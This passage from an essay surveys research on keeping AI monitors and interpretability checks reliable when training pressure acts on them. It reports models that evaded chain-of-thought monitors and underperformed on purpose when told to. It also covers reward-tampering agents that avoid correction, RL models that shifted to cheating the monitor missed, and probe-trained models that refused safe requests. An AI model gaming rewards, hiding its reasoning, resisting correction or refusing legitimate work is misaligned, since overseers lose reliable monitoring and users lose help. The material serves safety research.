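Developers have adopted part of the rule. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that OpenAI, in a paper on one of its training methods, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, have both said that the model which grades answers for good conduct does not see the chain of thought. But an earlier stage of OpenAI's method trains the reasoning directly, using examples of reasoning about safety rules. The essay argues that this is probably harmless, because the examples reward the same conduct in the reasoning and in the answer, but it calls this argument vague.

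Companies have also broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an OpenAI post about recent models whose chain of thought some automatic graders had scored during reinforcement learning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. According to the 2026 essay, Anthropic has repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that its procedures were inadequate. A check is therefore held out only if the company can verify that nothing in a complicated training system has used it.

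OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* measures how useful its models' reasoning is to a monitor. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. It reports that models which think for longer tend to be more monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability by much. It also found that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger one while being easier to monitor, though this took more computing.

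GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

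OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. However, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's more detailed report, which says that the model was also less monitorable than earlier models in standard evaluations. The safety overview doesn't explain the drop, and lower monitorability isn't by itself evidence that anybody trained on the reasoning.

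The same overview says that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is less reassuring if the system that raised the flags was worse at catching Astra than at catching Sol, though OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favoured Astra. The company concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

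OpenAI's plans give such audits more weight. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from later that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, and that a model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Testing during training lets developers stop a bad run early, but it also gives them many more chances to adjust their methods in response to the test, so OpenAI would have to withhold some evaluations from the people making those adjustments.

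## Designing the system so that pressure does not reach the check

A held-out check loses some of its value each time developers act on its results, so they have to use it sparingly. Some researchers are looking for designs that would let a check stay in constant use. One approach is to give the system no reason to alter the check. Another is to let the check's results affect what the system learns, but stop that learning from changing what the check reads.

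### Drawing what a planner could gain

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems, to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own rewards. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utilities it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else that can vary. Solid arrows run from causes to the things they can affect. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

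For the planner at the chemical company, a square would stand for today's choice of plan. A solid arrow would run from it to a circle for tomorrow's state of the plant. Another would run to a circle for tomorrow's state of the checker, because the planner could edit the checker's file. Both circles would have arrows to a diamond for tomorrow's reward, which is the saving minus any penalty from the checker as it exists tomorrow.

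Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can do so and the event would raise its reward. An agent can have such a goal only for something on a chain of arrows from one of its decisions to a utility. The company wants the planner to earn its reward by the chain that runs through the plant. But another chain runs through the checker, so the planner may have a reason to change the checker.

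If the diagram is accurate and no chain of arrows runs through the checker, the planner gains nothing by changing the checker, however capable the planner is. Everitt and colleagues therefore prefer removing the chain to isolating or encrypting the checker, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. The presence of a chain does not prove that the planner has a reason to change the checker, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible.

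### Judging the future by today's reward function

The chain disappears if the planner simulates what would follow from each plan and scores the result with the checker it has today, even if the plan would replace that checker. When the checker is a reward function, this is called current-reward-function optimization, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of themselves.

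Suppose the planner could delete the checker's list of dangers and then carry out a plan that saves $5 million but that today's checker would penalize by $20 million. An ordinary planner predicts no penalty once the list is gone, so it values the scheme at $5 million. A planner that uses today's checker to judge the same outcome values the scheme at minus $15 million. For much the same reason, Turner's diamond-loving agent rejects the plan to make its own evaluator output infinity.

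Reward functions sometimes need to change, however, and an agent's response depends on how it treats later changes when it plans. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the reward for rocks or for diamonds by standing on two other squares that act as switches.

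| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Uses the switches so that both objects earn reward | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and considers later changes | Keeps away from the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches | Diamonds |

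The agent that considers later changes predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds. Collecting diamonds has no value under its present function, so it avoids the correction. The agent that ignores later changes plans as if its present function will never change. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, and it collects diamonds once corrected. It may waste some effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area and later clearing them out.

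At the chemical company, a planner that considers later changes would protect the checker from an engineer about to delete it by mistake, but also from one who had come to fix it. A planner that ignores later changes would not protect it from either, which is better if the company expects to make corrections.

These results depend on assumptions that designers could easily miss. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a regulator gave more freedom to planners with strict-looking checkers, a planner could gain by making its checker look strict, and the diagram would again contain a chain through the checker. Everitt and colleagues expect many real settings will not fully satisfy their assumptions, and they recommend judging case by case how much this matters.

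### Altering a check and exploiting its errors

Using today's checker to judge the future does not make that checker more accurate. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, from gaming a badly specified reward function. An agent can game a reward function without tampering, by reaching a state that the function wrongly rewards highly.

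If the checker's list omits the frost-prone valve, the checker approves a plan to delay inspecting that valve. A planner that relies on today's checker ranks this plan just as highly as an ordinary planner would. If the planner also considers later changes to the checker, it has a reason to stop the company from adding the valve to the list, so the design would protect this error along with the rest of the checker.

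Removing an arrow cannot solve this problem. The company doesn't want the planner to influence the checker's list, so it loses nothing by removing that route to a higher reward. But the verdict has to depend on the plan, or the checker would be useless. The same arrow from plan to verdict lets the planner win approval with a harmless plan or with a harmful one that the checker misjudges. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that inputs which fool an imperfect system do not show up prominently in this kind of analysis.

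An agent can also leave its reward function alone and falsify the information it receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Bill Hibbard proposed one remedy in 2012, which is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on what the camera shows. An agent that had taped up the pictures could still believe the real diamonds were somewhere else, and would then earn nothing for the fake ones.

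For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can game it by adopting them. A probe on the planner's activations would have the same weakness.

Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that treat the right reward function as something to discover, as in assistance games. Under similar assumptions, such an agent wants to change the user's feedback only to make it more informative, so it could treat the missing valve as a mistake to clear up. However, the agent never observes the right reward function, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to what the user wants, and its designers have to tell it. If they get this wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction. It might also go too far to get information, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues accept that their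 designs leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Even if an agent has no reason to tamper with a check, training can break the check by changing what a probe reads. Steven Byrnes has proposed a design that might prevent this. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), he agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that simply training language models against interpretability tools is almost certainly a very bad idea, but he argues that the human brain does something similar without the same obvious failure.

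Byrnes uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they learn that a friend far away is suffering, even though they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to the belief itself. That system therefore acts like a probe. It detects something in the complicated model of the world that the brain has learned, and uses the result as a reward or penalty.

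Byrnes's explanation of why this can work has four steps:

1. Beliefs and desires are different things. A person can expect rain without wanting it.
2. The brain stores them in different places and updates them in different ways. Beliefs improve through prediction, and rewards train desires.
3. The reward system reads beliefs.
4. The resulting reward changes desires but does not directly change the beliefs that the system reads.

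"The loop doesn't close," he writes. The check influences learning, but no update directly makes the check less accurate.

As a simplified model, Byrnes treats desires as a set of weights that turn beliefs about a plan into a score. Imagine that the planner predicts a saving of 5 and one injury, and scores the plan as

5 + (w × 1)

where w is how much it cares about injuries. At first w is 0 and the plan scores 5. A probe detects the predicted injury and lowers the reward, and training moves w to −10, which brings the score down to −5. In an ordinary network, training could have raised the reward by making the predicted injury harder for the probe to detect. Here it can't, because rewards do not change the planner's predictions. Those change only when events prove them wrong.

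One reader suggested another explanation, that compassion survives because an accurate idea of what other people feel is useful in many ways. Byrnes replied that this usefulness would preserve the accurate idea but not the reward system's access to it. People whose brains had got around the check would still know that a friend was suffering, but the knowledge would no longer affect them.

### How the separation can fail

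On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the planner already knows two ways of deceiving the company, only one of which sets off a deception probe. Improving its predictions would not create the undetected method or push the planner towards it. But if the planner happened to use that method and earned a good reward, training would make it more likely to use it again. A plan that partly evaded the probe might also earn slightly more reward than usual, and training could then improve it step by step.

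Cundy and Gleave's models learned in much the same way to tell the lies that their detector missed. Separating beliefs from desires stops rewards from directly creating an undetected method, but rewards can still select one.

Byrnes still considers his design much less obviously doomed than training a language model in the same way, because the reward can't directly change what the system has learned about the world. If the system's beliefs contain no evasive plan, the reward does not directly add one.

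Desires also affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what people do and pay attention to. Someone who finds it painful to think about a sick friend can help the friend, or can stop calling and so avoid the bad news. Someone who wants approval can earn it or spend time with flatterers. Byrnes says that problems like these make human social instincts less reliably kind in practice than they look in theory.

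Byrnes thinks many intelligent autistic adults are another example. He suggests that some innate social reactions, such as the response to eye contact, are so strong for them that they learn in early childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid triggering those reactions. They may understand perfectly well that somebody is angry with them without having the immediate reaction other people would. This is Byrnes's own interpretation, but it describes how a check could lose its effect while the belief it is supposed to detect remains accurate.

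Another reader doubted that the brain has such a system for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states, though he could imagine one for moving an object. Byrnes does not claim to have a solution. He says the approach might not be viable but deserves more study.

### Limiting which weights an update can change

Byrnes sees the separation of beliefs from desires as a huge difference between brains and language models. In a typical language model, training on rewards can adjust the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Designers would need to build this separation themselves to apply his idea.

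Gradient routing is one possible tool. Training algorithms use gradients to work out how to change each weight to improve the model's score. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that a given training example can alter only chosen weights. *Gradient Routing* (Turner, 2024) presents it as a way to confine particular abilities to known parts of a network. For instance, a model that learns to help with research may also learn a lot about human psychology, and its developers might not want it to use that knowledge to manipulate them.

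A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested letting rewards from interpretability tools change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter did not know whether a language model has such weights, or whether designers could create them without making the model much less capable. Even if they could, the rewards might still undermine the tools indirectly.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related design. The researchers add two sets of weights to a language model and delete one of them after training. During training, a monitor reads the model's work and flags some of the cheating. Flagged attempts update only the weights that will be deleted, while all other attempts update both sets. A flag never lowers the reward, so the model gains nothing by getting past the monitor.

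In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and could cheat in any of several ways to earn full reward. The monitor caught every instance of one kind of cheating and missed all the others. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using the kind that the monitor caught but cheated in another way on about 26 per cent of puzzles. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

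With gradient routing, the model cheated openly during training, at rates of up to 38 per cent. Once the researchers deleted the disposable set of weights, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero. In a version of the task that made cheating impossible, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When every attempt had updated both sets of weights, deleting one set left a model that still cheated on about 22 per cent of puzzles.

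In this experiment, the model hardly ever tried undetected cheating, even though such cheating would have updated the weights that the researchers kept. Detected cheating already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from discovering another kind. A penalty removes that reward and gives the model a reason to look for cheating that the monitor misses.

The researchers suggest two other explanations for cases in which undetected cheating does occur. The disposable weights may already make such cheating likely, so the other weights have less to learn from it. Or the disposable weights may contain features useful for cheating in general, and so absorb most of each update. The evidence for both explanations is limited.

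They also tried six small tasks with a much weaker model. In one, the model earned a bonus for including any of four emphatic words in its answer, but the monitor recognised only three of them. Penalising flagged answers led the model to use the fourth word consistently, which was the nearest unblocked strategy. Across the six tasks, routing reduced cheating more than any other method. But for part of the training, the researchers also penalised flagged answers from the version they meant to keep, so the monitor still had some effect on the reward.

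In a further experiment, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents. Half of the records showed cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with routing never did. The model before this training cheated on about 30 per cent of the tasks, and so did a model trained only on honest records. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods produced so little cheating that the comparison was unclear. The researchers also trained only one model with each method.

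Gradient routing also has drawbacks. The model may learn useful skills in the weights that the researchers later delete. A simple penalty often led to better performance on the intended task. If the model cheats on every attempt, training has no honest work to reinforce. Cheating can also survive if what the disposable weights learn from detected cases does not carry over to undetected ones. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, so their results don't show how often routing would be the better choice.

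The experiments support the idea that developers can use an imperfect check in training without rewarding the model for evading it. This idea is narrower than Byrnes's proposal, which the experiments don't test directly. They separate wanted from unwanted behaviour rather than beliefs from desires, and their monitors evaluate the model's output rather than its internal activations.

### Choosing what a model learns from each example

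Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the experiments on factual corrections, wants to use checks on a model's internals throughout training. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes using interpretability to find out what a model would learn from each example and then choosing what to keep. For instance, training on arithmetic written in a pirate's voice would teach a model both arithmetic and pirate talk. Interpretability tools could divide the resulting update into labelled parts, and developers could keep the arithmetic and discard the rest.

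According to the essay, simply removing the pirate part from each update fails because, if the data reward pirate talk, the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this, and calls its general principle "not fighting backprop". (Backpropagation, or backprop, works backwards through a network to calculate how each weight should change.) For example, Prasad and colleagues ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model.

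Critics saw the proposal as another case of training on the tools developers need for inspection. One said the essay reminded him of a clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another argued that choosing among the parts of an update would help only if developers could identify every part and interpret it correctly, because otherwise the optimization pressure would move into the parts they did not understand.

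Goodfire proposes to address the worry about inspection by training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. The training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. Tests before release can use slower, more thorough methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire acknowledges in the essay that this solution is hypothetical, and that both sets of tools may rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information and so fail together.

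Later work from the company supports part of the criticism. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image classifier on photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They wanted it to ignore the background, so they penalised it for using the direction in its activations representing the background. When they kept that direction fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different one. Other methods removed everything a simple probe could read about the background at one layer, but a more complicated probe could still detect it there. Within two layers, simple probes could detect it too.

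Their mathematical analysis of a simplified network explains why. If designers block one representation of a useful feature, another starts to grow immediately, at a rate that depends on how much the feature would help with the task. Because this requires no intention to evade the block, the researchers prefer the term "circumvention" to "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to conceal.

Whether a check keeps working can depend on what the penalty measures. Some of the penalties in the bird experiment multiplied how strongly the background was present in the activations by how much the output depended on it. As with the penalty for harmful plans, the network can lower the product by reducing either quantity. Reducing the first makes the background harder for a probe to detect. A penalty only on how much the output depends on the background does not directly reward that change.

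When the researchers penalised the final layer of a fully trainable network, the original probe still worked almost perfectly with penalties on dependence alone, but fell close to chance with the most accurate penalties. All of the penalties raised the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from about 52 per cent to at least 93 per cent. Penalising dependence alone is close to what Byrnes wants, because it changes how the network uses information without rewarding it for hiding that information. But the background was easy to label, and recognising birds is much simpler than judging whether a plan is deceptive.

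Fel and colleagues also tested probes as part of the reward for language models. In one experiment, a model played a number game and could look up the answer in a file it was not supposed to open. Ordinary training made it open the file every time. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated this, and the model learned to solve the puzzles honestly. The probe's accuracy fell from 98 to 57 per cent when the training algorithm could work backwards through the probe, but stayed between 87 and 90 per cent when it could not. A new probe was at least 97 per cent accurate in either case.

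In another experiment, the researchers trained two models to give less harmful answers, with the reward based on a harmfulness score from a frozen copy of each model. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the original probe remained almost as accurate as before. The models also refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for models trained directly through a probe. In these tests, a company evaluated its own approach, and this experiment used one training run for each setting.

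Even with the copy frozen, longer training led the models to answer with long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the copy rated as harmless.
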